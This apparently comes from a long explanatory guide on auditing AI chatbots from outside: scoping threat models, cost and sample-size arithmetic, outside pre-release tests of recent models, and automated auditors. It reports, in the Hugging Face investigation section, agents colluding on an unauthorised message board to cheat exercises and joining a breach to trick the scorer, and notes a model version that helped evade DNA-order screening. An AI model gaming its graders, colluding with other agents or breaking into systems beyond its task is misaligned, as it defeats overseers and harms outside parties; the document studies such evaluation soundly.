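Hiring discrimination is a convenient example, because describing it in detail helps nobody do harm. Suppose that employers have started pasting job applications into the public chatbot and asking whom to interview. Written out in full, the threat model and its criterion might look like this:

| Part | Hiring discrimination |
|---|---|
| Actor | An employer filling an office job, with no wish to discriminate |
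| Access | An ordinary paid account, with the company's usual safeguards on |
| Capability | Scoring a CV from 1 to 10 against a job advertisement |
| Steps | The employer pastes in the advertisement and the CVs, interviews everyone who scores 7 or more, and never reads the other CVs |
| Victim | Women whose CVs score lower than identical CVs from men |
| Criterion | The chatbot fails if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men |

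Changing any row changes the test. If the employer wanted to keep women out, the auditor would need to test whether the chatbot obeys an instruction to discriminate, which is different from testing how it scores CVs when nobody mentions sex.

The access row determines which system the auditor is testing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, several independent testers reported that they couldn't fully evaluate it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, and on one benchmark it did one or the other with every prompt. The weaker model's answers are the right ones to grade for a threat model about ordinary customers, but an auditor can learn very little from them about what someone who gets around the safeguards could do.

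To run the hiring test, the auditor could write 1,000 CVs, put a man's name on one copy of each and a woman's name on another, and submit every copy in a separate conversation. Suppose 400 of the men's copies and 340 of the women's score 7 or more. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is then

0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85

The chatbot passes, because 0.85 is above the 80% threshold, a rule of thumb from American employment regulators. But chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time, so an auditor whose criterion was "no statistically significant difference" would fail the same chatbot on the same replies. The auditor therefore needs to choose the criterion before seeing any results.

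The CV test also leaves part of the threat model unexamined. It checks only the chatbot's scoring, which is one link in the causal chain that Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to trace. The auditor has assumed that employers never read the low-scoring CVs, and if most employers do read them, the ratio overstates the harm.

### The arithmetic of scope

The hiring test covers one actor, one kind of harm, one form of access, one set of tools and one language. Suppose that the auditor draws up a modest range of alternatives:

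- five actor types: a well-meaning user, a business, a petty criminal, an organised gang and a government
- eight harm areas: discrimination, fraud, bad medical advice, emotional dependence, loss of privacy, manipulation, cyber-attacks and weapons
- three access settings: a free account, a paid programming interface, and a copy of the model that someone has retrained
- three tool set-ups: text only, web search, and control of email and payments
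- four languages

These make 5 × 8 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 combinations. An audit that tests four threat models, each in one setting, covers about 0.3% of them.

The share depends on how finely the auditor divides up the possibilities, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean the audit is poor. Adding a fifth language raises the total to 1,800 combinations and lowers the share to 0.2%, although the audit is the same. Some combinations also make little sense, such as a government with a free account becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

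Many of the other threat models overlap. The chatbot receives only the prompt, so if a petty criminal and an organised gang send the same request for a scam message, they get the same range of replies, and one test covers both. Results may carry over less well between languages, or from a chatbot that can only produce text to one that can also send email. The auditor can check this by running a small sample in the second setting before deciding whether to run a full test there.

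The combinations also differ enormously in how much they matter. One way to allow for this is to give each combination *i* a weight *wᵢ*, equal to its likelihood multiplied by its severity, and to define coverage as

*C* = (sum of *wᵢ* over the combinations tested) / (sum of *wᵢ* over all combinations)

Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,440 combinations have a weight of 1, another 400 have a weight of 10, and the remaining 40 have a weight of 1,000, for a total weight of 45,000. Four tests from the lightest group cover 0.009% of the total, and four from the heaviest group cover 8.9%. Now suppose that the heaviest 40 are four threats, each repeated in ten similar settings, and that a result in one setting holds in the other nine. One test of each threat then covers 89%. An auditor can get almost any percentage this way, so a coverage figure is of little use unless the reader can see the grid and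 the weights.

Weighting is more useful for deciding what to test. Suppose hiring discrimination through the chatbot is practically certain and has a severity of 100. Multiplying the two gives it a weight of 100. Help with a biological weapon might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an attack in a given year and a severity of a million, for a weight of 1,000. An auditor who went by weight would therefore test for weapons help first, even though hiring discrimination is far more likely.

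This order depends heavily on the probability estimate, though. If the chance of an attack is really one in 100,000, the weapon's weight drops to 10 and hiring comes first again. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity only in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because rare catastrophes have little or no historical data. Two careful assessors could easily differ by two bands about something that has never happened, which is enough to reverse the choice here.

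A test's value depends on what it would add as well as on the threat's weight. If three other groups have already tested the weapon threat on the same model, a fourth test will probably teach people less than a first test for hiring discrimination. A test that couldn't change anyone's decision is a poor use of the budget, however severe the threat.

### A scope written into law

New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, specifies what an audit of a hiring tool must test, so auditors don't have to choose. It requires impact ratios only for sex and for race or ethnicity. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor must be independent, the first audit must take place before an employer uses the tool, a summary must be published, and breaking the law can cost up to $1,500 per instance.

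This is a tiny part of the threat surface, and only a small part of hiring discrimination. A tool could turn down every applicant over 50, or everyone who mentions a disability, and still have perfect impact ratios for sex and race. But every auditor has to calculate the same ratios, so an applicant or journalist can compare one tool with another. The company that pays for the audit also can't leave out a required ratio that it expects to be bad.

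### Outside tests of recent models

No comparable rule sets a list of ratios for general-purpose models, so the scope of an outside test depends mostly on what the developer and tester agree on. Developers describe many of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish when they release a model.

The table below shows outside tests of three models released between September and November 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's summary of its safety findings for Claude Fable 5.1. Further details come from three testers' reports: SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A dash marks a detail missing from the published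 summaries.

| Outside tester | Model | Threats tested | Time given | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological misuse | 18 days from first access to final report | Several versions, including one without biological safeguards |
| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | Unaided attack on one simulated company network | – | Versions with cyber safeguards disabled |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Offensive hacking, in three sets of tests | – | – |
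| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Misaligned behaviour, and whether monitors can detect it | – | – |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Misaligned behaviour | – | – |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | – | – |
| METR | Claude Fable 5.1 | Automation of AI research | – | – |

Each test covers only one or two harm areas, though it may cover them in depth. One of Irregular's three sets contains 226 hacking challenges, all within a single harm area in the auditor's grid. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. AISI's network had no planted weakness, so the models had to find their own way in, and both versions of Astra did.

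SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, used several question sets on virology and laboratory work, two tests in which the model acts as an agent, a test of refusals, and manual checks by its own virologists. In one of the agent tests, the model tries to evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio ran this test on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer biological filters switched off, and the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

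This is a good argument for narrow audits. A generalist with two weeks might not have known the test was worth running. Someone with an ordinary account would have seen nothing wrong, because every version with the full public safeguards refused the task throughout. SecureBio also worked by sending inputs and reading outputs, but it could test versions with some of the safeguards removed.

The subjects in the table also match the developers' priorities fairly closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests into three tracked categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic also brought METR back, and its November system card includes a METR report on capabilities, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

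None of the tests in the table covers hiring, medical advice or emotional dependence. OpenAI reports testing GPT-6 Astra's answers about health and its handling of emotional reliance among teenagers, but presents these as its own evaluations. Weighting threats by severity could justify some of this division of labour, since weapons and large cyber-attacks might do far more damage than a biased CV score. But the division also means readers mostly have to trust the developer on the harms its customers are most likely to encounter.

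### The Hugging Face investigation

An audit's scope can be small even when the auditors have unusually rich access, as in the six-day outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

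This was an incident inquiry, not a black-box audit. The breach had already happened, so the investigators didn't have to guess which threat to examine. They read records instead of sending prompts. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and talked to OpenAI's staff.

The seven agreed questions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were.

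OpenAI also limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of the company's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators did not examine either of these.

Within those limits, they found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board to help each other cheat on the exercises, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. It would be hard to discover any of this by querying a chatbot from outside.

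To read all the transcripts between them in six days, the three researchers would each have had to get through about 72 a day. METR (2026) describes the transcripts as extremely long and says that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI for this, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, though they took no payment. METR calls the answers to the seven questions preliminary.

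Redwood Research reports that OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from what the investigators published, except an outline of the scope and terms. No law required OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's law on frontier models defines the incidents developers must report quite narrowly, and the breach did not qualify.

Greenblatt calls OpenAI's release of the transcripts an excellent precedent, and it probably is, because outsiders rarely see such records. But a customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's agents today would presumably want to know whether the repairs work, which the inquiry wasn't allowed to address.

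### Why scopes stay small

The limits on the Hugging Face inquiry are fairly typical. Cen and Alur describe how an external auditor usually signs a contract that sets the scope of the work. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A company could use this influence to steer auditors towards questions it expects to do well on, or to get help with the risks that worry it most. Outsiders can't tell which has happened unless they see the terms.

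Journalists and other auditors without a contract can test anything, but SecureBio's most important finding could not be observed in the public product. An auditor may therefore have to give up some freedom over scope to get the access needed to test for a particular threat.

Release dates also limit what a tester can cover. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and the model came out on 17 November. A tester who thought of a new threat halfway through would have had about ten days to design a test, run it, check the results and persuade the developer to act. Repeating old tests on the new versions would have been a better use of that time.

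Virologists can judge whether an answer about a virus would help an attacker, but they have no special insight into bank fraud or employment discrimination. Adding a harm area therefore often means adding a team, with its own tests and its own experts to grade the replies, which raises the cost of the audit.

Some of these limits would be easier to change than others. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when new issues emerge. A developer could agree to both immediately. Giving every tester three months before each release would be much harder, at least while developers are releasing new models every few weeks.

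### Can narrow audits add up?

Defenders of specialised testing can reply that no single audit needs to cover everything. Brundage and colleagues accept that an individual audit may focus on particular domains, as long as audits as a whole are comprehensive. They suggest subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the range of expertise. Biologists would test for biological risks and labour economists for hiring discrimination, and a reader would combine the results.

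For this to work, the audits have to cover different threats. Ten audits of four threat models each could cover 40 threats, but they can cover at most eight if they all choose from the same eight prominent ones. For GPT-6 Astra alone, the outside tests in the table include two on hacking and two on misaligned behaviour. Some repetition is valuable because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but it doesn't cover any additional threats.

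The results also have to be about the same system. SecureBio tested two versions of "GPT-6.2 Astra" with the outer filters off. The early version refused 2.1% of requests, and the updated one refused 100%. If a biology team had tested the early version and a fraud team the updated one, nobody could safely have combined their findings to judge the released model. Each team would need to record which version it tested and which safeguards were on, and someone would have to repeat the important tests on the final version.

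A harder problem is that some threats cross specialities. A criminal might use the chatbot to talk an employee into revealing a password, and then to move through the employer's network. A persuasion test that ends with the message and a hacking test that begins inside the network would both miss the combined attack. Brundage and colleagues warn more generally against treating a test of one component as enough to judge the whole. At least one team would have to test complete attacks.

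Finally, someone has to keep the list of threats, notice which ones no team has chosen, and find the money to test them. Specialists can't be expected to do this because each knows only part of the list, and a developer has little reason to pay for an embarrassing test that nobody demands. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could do it. New York's law shows that even a city can get auditors to test for a harm they might otherwise have ignored, but also that auditors may test only for exactly what the law requires.

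## Estimating the cost in queries, expert time and money

A regulator or large customer who wants to fund the tests that specialists leave out needs an idea of what they would cost. If an auditor tests *U* successive versions of the chatbot, the total is roughly

*C* = *D* + *U* × (*T* × *S* × *I* × *R* × *p* + *E*)

where

- *D* is the cost of designing the tests, which includes writing the prompts, setting the pass criteria and building any simulated workplace or computer network
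- *T* is the number of threat models
- *S* is the number of settings for each threat model, such as languages or sets of tools
- *I* is the number of test items in each setting
- *R* is the number of times the auditor repeats each item, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time
- *p* is the price of one run, which may be a single reply or a long task by an agent
- *E* is the cost of having experts review the results for one version.

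Suppose the auditor tests four threat models in three settings, with 500 items per setting, and runs each item five times. This makes 4 × 3 × 500 × 5 = 30,000 runs per version. Assume that a text reply costs one cent, an agent run costs 50 cents, and designing the tests costs $20,000 per threat model. Assume also that experts who charge $100 an hour review a tenth of the results, spending three minutes on each.

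| Cost | Text replies | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test design, once | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Runs, per version | $300 | $15,000 |
| Expert review, per version | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total for one version | $95,300 | $110,000 |
| Total for six versions | $171,800 | $260,000 |

These prices are illustrative, and the right-hand column is probably too low, because an agent's transcript takes much longer than three minutes to read. In the left-hand column, queries make up only 0.3% of the cost of the first version.

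### How many clean runs are enough?

The number of runs depends on how rare a failure the auditor wants to rule out. Suppose that the chatbot fails on each run with probability *q*, and that the runs are independent. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the auditor sets this probability to 5%:

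(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a failure give a bound of 1%, and 2,000 give 0.15%.

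Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure. At 50 cents per agent run, that costs $150,000 for one combination of threat model and setting, and $3 million for twenty. If people used the chatbot a million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would still mean ten failures a day.

The $3 million estimate assumes that no run fails. If one does, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs about 470,000 runs to get back to 1 in 100,000. An auditor who wants to be 95% sure that all twenty bounds hold at once needs about 600,000 failure-free runs for each, which doubles the cost to $6 million.

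The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws trials from the same distribution as real use. An auditor who runs 500 prompts 600 times each has 300,000 trials but still learns little about how the chatbot would handle a 501st prompt. And if an automatic grader misses a fifth of failures, the true bound is a quarter higher than the auditor thinks.

The rule therefore suits accidental harms, such as a wrong drug dose, better than deliberate ones. A fraudster keeps rewording a request until the chatbot complies, rather than sending a random sample of prompts, and may succeed within an hour against a system that has passed 300,000 ordinary trials.

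Many tests don't need to be this strict. Testing for a harm that people could tolerate in one reply out of a hundred would take 300 agent runs, which would cost $150 at 50 cents each. Each tenfold cut in the tolerated rate multiplies the number of runs by ten, so auditors can save a lot of money by deciding which harms need a very low bound.

### What agent runs cost

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares AI agents on tasks such as coding and web browsing, and reports each agent's running cost as well as its accuracy. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the leaderboard's 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar total for a slightly larger set of results, and finds that testing one agent on eight of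 the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800.

Costs vary widely around the average. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, a full test of one agent cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. Spending more didn't reliably produce better results. On a set of 300 web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42% right.

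More recent prices are lower for some kinds of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 555 tasks in simulated business systems. Running them all cost $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna (about 0.9 cents per task) and $191 with Claude Opus 5 (about 34 cents per task). The two models' scores differed by only two percentage points. These figures exclude the cost of the models that simulated the agents' environment and graded their work.

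An auditor of Claude Opus 5 has to pay to run that model, whereas a business choosing an assistant could reasonably pick a cheaper one. At these prices, 300,000 runs would cost about $2,600 with Luna and $103,000 with Opus 5.

Repeating runs also raises the cost quickly. Hugging Face's article cites an agent benchmark on which success can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

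Researchers have found ways to shorten some tests. One method cuts the 14,000 exam questions in MMLU to 100 and still estimates a model's score to within about 2%. Agent benchmarks can be shortened by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 if they are still to rank agents correctly. These methods work for averages and rankings but don't help much with rare failures. By the rule of three, a model that gives 100 answers without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3%.

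### Giving the agent enough time to succeed

The price of a run also depends on how long the auditor lets the agent work. Developers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word, and evaluators typically stop an agent after a set number of tokens. An agent that fails within that limit might have succeeded with more tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when the institute raised these limits. Agents solved about 8% of its hacking exercises only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some exercises took as many as 50 million. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could usually complete exercises that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million, ones that take about four hours. With less than 30 million tokens, no model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly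 20 hours.

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a run that uses its whole budget costs $5 with the lower limit and $100 with the higher one. Running 100 exercises six times each would therefore cost up to $3,000 with the lower limit and up to $60,000 with the higher one. The 50 cents per run in the earlier example would buy only 250,000 tokens, enough for a short office task but far too few for a serious attempt at a hacking exercise.

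AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. An auditor who keeps the same token limit from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. Longer tasks make this worse. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. At $2 per million tokens, a single attempt at a week-long task would cost thousands of dollars.

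Larger budgets didn't help on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The chatbot's auditor could therefore spend less on the medical test and more on the hacking test. Running a few tasks at several budgets would show whether scores are still rising. If they are, the measured score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

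### What human work costs

Some of the most expensive parts of an evaluation involve people rather than queries. METR (2026) gives costs for two sets of biology questions and for a trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. METR has also paid people to attempt the tasks it gives to AI agents. These attempts, called human baselines, let METR express an agent's abilities in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports how many hours the baselines took, and one of its co-authors gave a cost for them in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

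| Work | What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | A set of virology questions | About $0.4 million (estimate) |
| LAB-Bench | A set of biology questions | $2.9 million |
| METR's human baselines | More than 800 timed attempts, lasting 2,529 hours | Over $150,000, plus task bounties and infrastructure |
| Laboratory trial | 153 beginners working over eight weeks | $1.9 million |

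The two question sets show that designing a test can be expensive, even though asking a model the questions costs very little. Auditors can spread the cost by reusing a question set on each new model, but not indefinitely. METR points out that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months. Once models score highly, the questions can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and somebody has to write harder ones.

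#### Human baselines

If the $150,000 covers the same 2,529 hours, METR paid at least $59 an hour for its baselines. Many of those hours didn't help measure how long tasks take, because METR sets a task's length from successful attempts, and on the longer tasks people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

Very long tasks are harder still. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. The *Notes*, written by a contributor, question these estimates, partly because contributors and their testers earned more if they reported more hours. But leaving out the estimated tasks barely changed the trend in the contributor's reanalysis, so cheaper estimates may be good enough for some purposes.

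#### Expert testing and review

The published summaries of six of the seven outside tests in the previous section omit the time allowed, so anyone planning to hire expert red-teamers has to make a rough guess. For example, hiring ten virologists to spend 80 hours each attacking a model would cost $80,000 at $100 an hour.

Checking results takes time as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 agent runs for each model, with six attempts at each task. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need fixing, and several people review any run in which the agent may have cheated. In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a result. METR says its capacity is limited and it can't promise to cover every important release.

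#### Trials with beginners

A model that answers virology questions well doesn't necessarily help a beginner do laboratory work. To test whether AI models give such help, researchers from METR and the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks related to making a virus. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), ran for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

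Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 5% of participants with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 7% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on most individual steps, but so few people finished all three tasks that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

By a standard calculation, a trial needs a little over 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 20%, and this one had about that many. It would need about 430 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The trial, which took eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, was therefore big enough to look for a large effect of AI, but not a moderate one.

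The trial directly tested only one threat model. It also took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The 2025 result may well understate how much current models help.

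Finding participants is also difficult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that invited more than 7,000 people, registered over 2,000 and ended up with 527 usable teams. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) avoided some of this work by recruiting beginners among the employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, but few auditors belong to an organization with thousands of employees.

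METR argues that talent, especially for running operations, limits these trials more than money does. It adds that most of the costs are fixed, so including another AI model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. It suggests running trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. Funding may be a bigger constraint for smaller groups. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time as the main barrier to studies with human participants, followed by funding. One had a complete plan for a $300,000 study but lost the grant that would have paid for it.

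### Will falling prices solve the problem?

AI is getting cheaper very quickly by some measures. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Other studies have measured different prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) looked at the cost of running benchmarks, both at a fixed score and with the best models available. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared quality-adjusted token prices with the prices of models already on sale.

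| Price | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a fixed benchmark score | Falls 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Reaching a fixed benchmark score | Falls 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A token, adjusted for quality | Falls 71% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| A token, adjusted for quality | Falls about 40% | Zhu |
| A token from a model already on sale | Falls about 7% | Zhu |
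| Running the best models available | Rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

These figures are consistent, though they cover different periods and benchmarks. Most of the fall in price comes from new models that offer more ability at a similar price, while the prices of existing models change little. The best models tend to reason for longer, so they use more tokens per task. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task.

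An auditor usually has to test a particular model, often the newest. Suppose the $150,000 test described earlier was of a leading model. If prices fell 13-fold over the next year, a model with the same ability might then cost about $11,500 to test. But if the company's new flagship cost three times as much to run as the old one, testing it would cost $450,000.

Falling prices help more with the other models an audit uses. The auditor can choose a cheap model to play the chatbot's customers or grade its replies, as long as it does the job well enough. Falling prices also help attackers. Cottier warns in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that an ability that is expensive to uncover today may soon be cheap for many people to use. He suggests that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

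### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is an AI agent that writes test scenarios, runs them on the audited model and scores the results. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, works this way. A person describes what to look for, one model acts as the user and simulates any tools, and another grades the finished conversation. An auditor could use Petri to turn one description of bank fraud into hundreds of different conversations with the chatbot.

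Using one model to simulate the user and another to grade the conversation reduces the cost of writing and grading tests, but makes each run more expensive because the auditor pays for three models. If the audited model costs 50 cents per conversation, the simulated user 50 cents and the grader 20 cents, each conversation costs $1.20, and 300,000 conversations cost $360,000 instead of $150,000.

Grading an agent's work can cost more than producing it. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. According to Hugging Face's article, one attempt costs about $400 with OpenAI's o1 model. Grading costs $66 per paper with a small model, but would cost about $830 with o1. Reading long transcripts can also be expensive, even when people do some of it. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach used around $300 in computing credits per transcript.

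People also have to check that automated tests measure the intended harm, since some of Emmerson and colleagues' reworded items no longer tested the original one. An auditor who skipped this check might report on hundreds of conversations that had little to do with the threat.

The auditor needs to check how often the grader flags harmless replies and how often it misses failures. If it wrongly flags 1% of 300,000 harmless replies, experts have 3,000 to read. At three minutes each, that takes 150 hours and costs $15,000. Missed failures are harder to find, because nobody reads the replies that the grader passes. To show with 95% confidence that the grader misses no more than 1% of failures, the auditor would need to test it on about 300 known failures, and it would have to catch every one. If the chatbot rarely fails, experts may have to write most of these examples themselves, and they may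 be easier to detect than real failures.

Automation should still make broad audits much cheaper. A team that once wrote 500 prompts by hand could spend the same time checking a sample of 5,000 machine-written ones. Automation can't replace a laboratory trial, though, because no number of simulated conversations can show whether a beginner can carry out the instructions.

### Is broad coverage too expensive?

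Cen and Alur say black-box audits are comparatively cheap, while Wisakanto and colleagues say thorough ones are prohibitively expensive. They can both be right, because one more query costs little but broad coverage costs a great deal.

Testing all 1,440 combinations of actors, harms and settings from the previous section, with 500 items per combination and five repeats of each, takes 3.6 million runs. If five actors and eight harm areas make 40 threat models, and the other prices from the first example still hold, the cost for one version of the chatbot is as follows.

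| Cost | Text replies | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Runs | $36,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Expert review | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Total | $2,636,000 | $4,400,000 |

The audit costs $2.6 million, and nearly 99% of that pays for people, since an extra text query costs only a cent. An auditor could cut the bill considerably by dropping combinations that overlap or make little sense. But the total leaves out some large costs. It covers only 2,500 runs per combination, far too few to rule out rare failures, and no trials with human participants. Ten such trials at $1.9 million each would add $19 million.

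These costs support Wisakanto and colleagues' claim that thorough coverage is expensive. But they don't show that black-box access is the reason, because an auditor with the model's weights would need the same virologists and laboratory trials.

Whether the cost is too high depends on who pays. Hugging Face's article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so a $2.6 million audit would add about 3% to 5%. A developer could afford that for a major release, but most university groups and newspapers couldn't. According to the article, academics, journalists and even government AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach the technical limits of what they could test.

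Sharing results would reduce duplicated spending. A developer, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model and publish little more than a score. If the first group released its full transcripts, the others could reuse them and spend their money on untested threats. But developers would have good reasons to withhold transcripts that describe how to make a weapon.

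### What deeper access costs

Inspecting the model's weights or activations adds some costs. An auditor who runs the model on their own hardware needs powerful chips. Hugging Face's article gives a rate of $2.50 an hour for one Nvidia H100 chip, so a model that needs sixteen of them costs about $29,000 a month to keep running. The auditor also needs people who can interpret what they find inside the model, as well as the subject experts they would need anyway.

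When auditors get deeper access, security may cost more than the chips. Goyal and colleagues explain that companies resist giving this access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. A company might therefore insist that auditors work in its offices, on its computers and under staff supervision, which would add to the cost and might make the auditors less independent. If the weights leaked, the developer could lose far more than the price of the audit.

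Black-box access also creates security risks and extra work, although usually less of each. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary queries to extract training data or train a copy of a model. When METR tests an unreleased model, its staff have to set up access controls before the first run. For open models, they look for a hosting company that keeps no records of METR's private tasks.

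Most of the extra cost of deeper access is fixed, whereas the cost of queries rises with every run. Access can sometimes save queries. Suppose that the chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying with a request for a scam message, and that its first word determines whether it complies. An auditor who can see the probability of each possible first word can learn the chance of compliance from one run. A black-box auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the chatbot comply at least once. At a cent each, those runs cost only $30, so access isn't worth much negotiation if that is all the auditor wants to know. If each run were a long agent run costing $100, the total would be $300,000.

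## Searching for failures when only outputs are visible

After choosing the threat models and setting a budget, the auditor looks for prompts that make the chatbot fail. The auditor can run a fixed set of test prompts, write new ones by hand, let a program search for bad replies, or have an AI agent act out whole scenarios.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box searches have several weaknesses. A system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors who see only the final reply can't test the system's components separately, including the filters on its inputs and outputs. The results also depend on how the auditor words the tests. Later experiments mostly support these points, although black-box search did surprisingly well in some.

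### The number of possible inputs

A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10⁸⁰ forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Changing a few words can also turn a refusal into a helpful answer.

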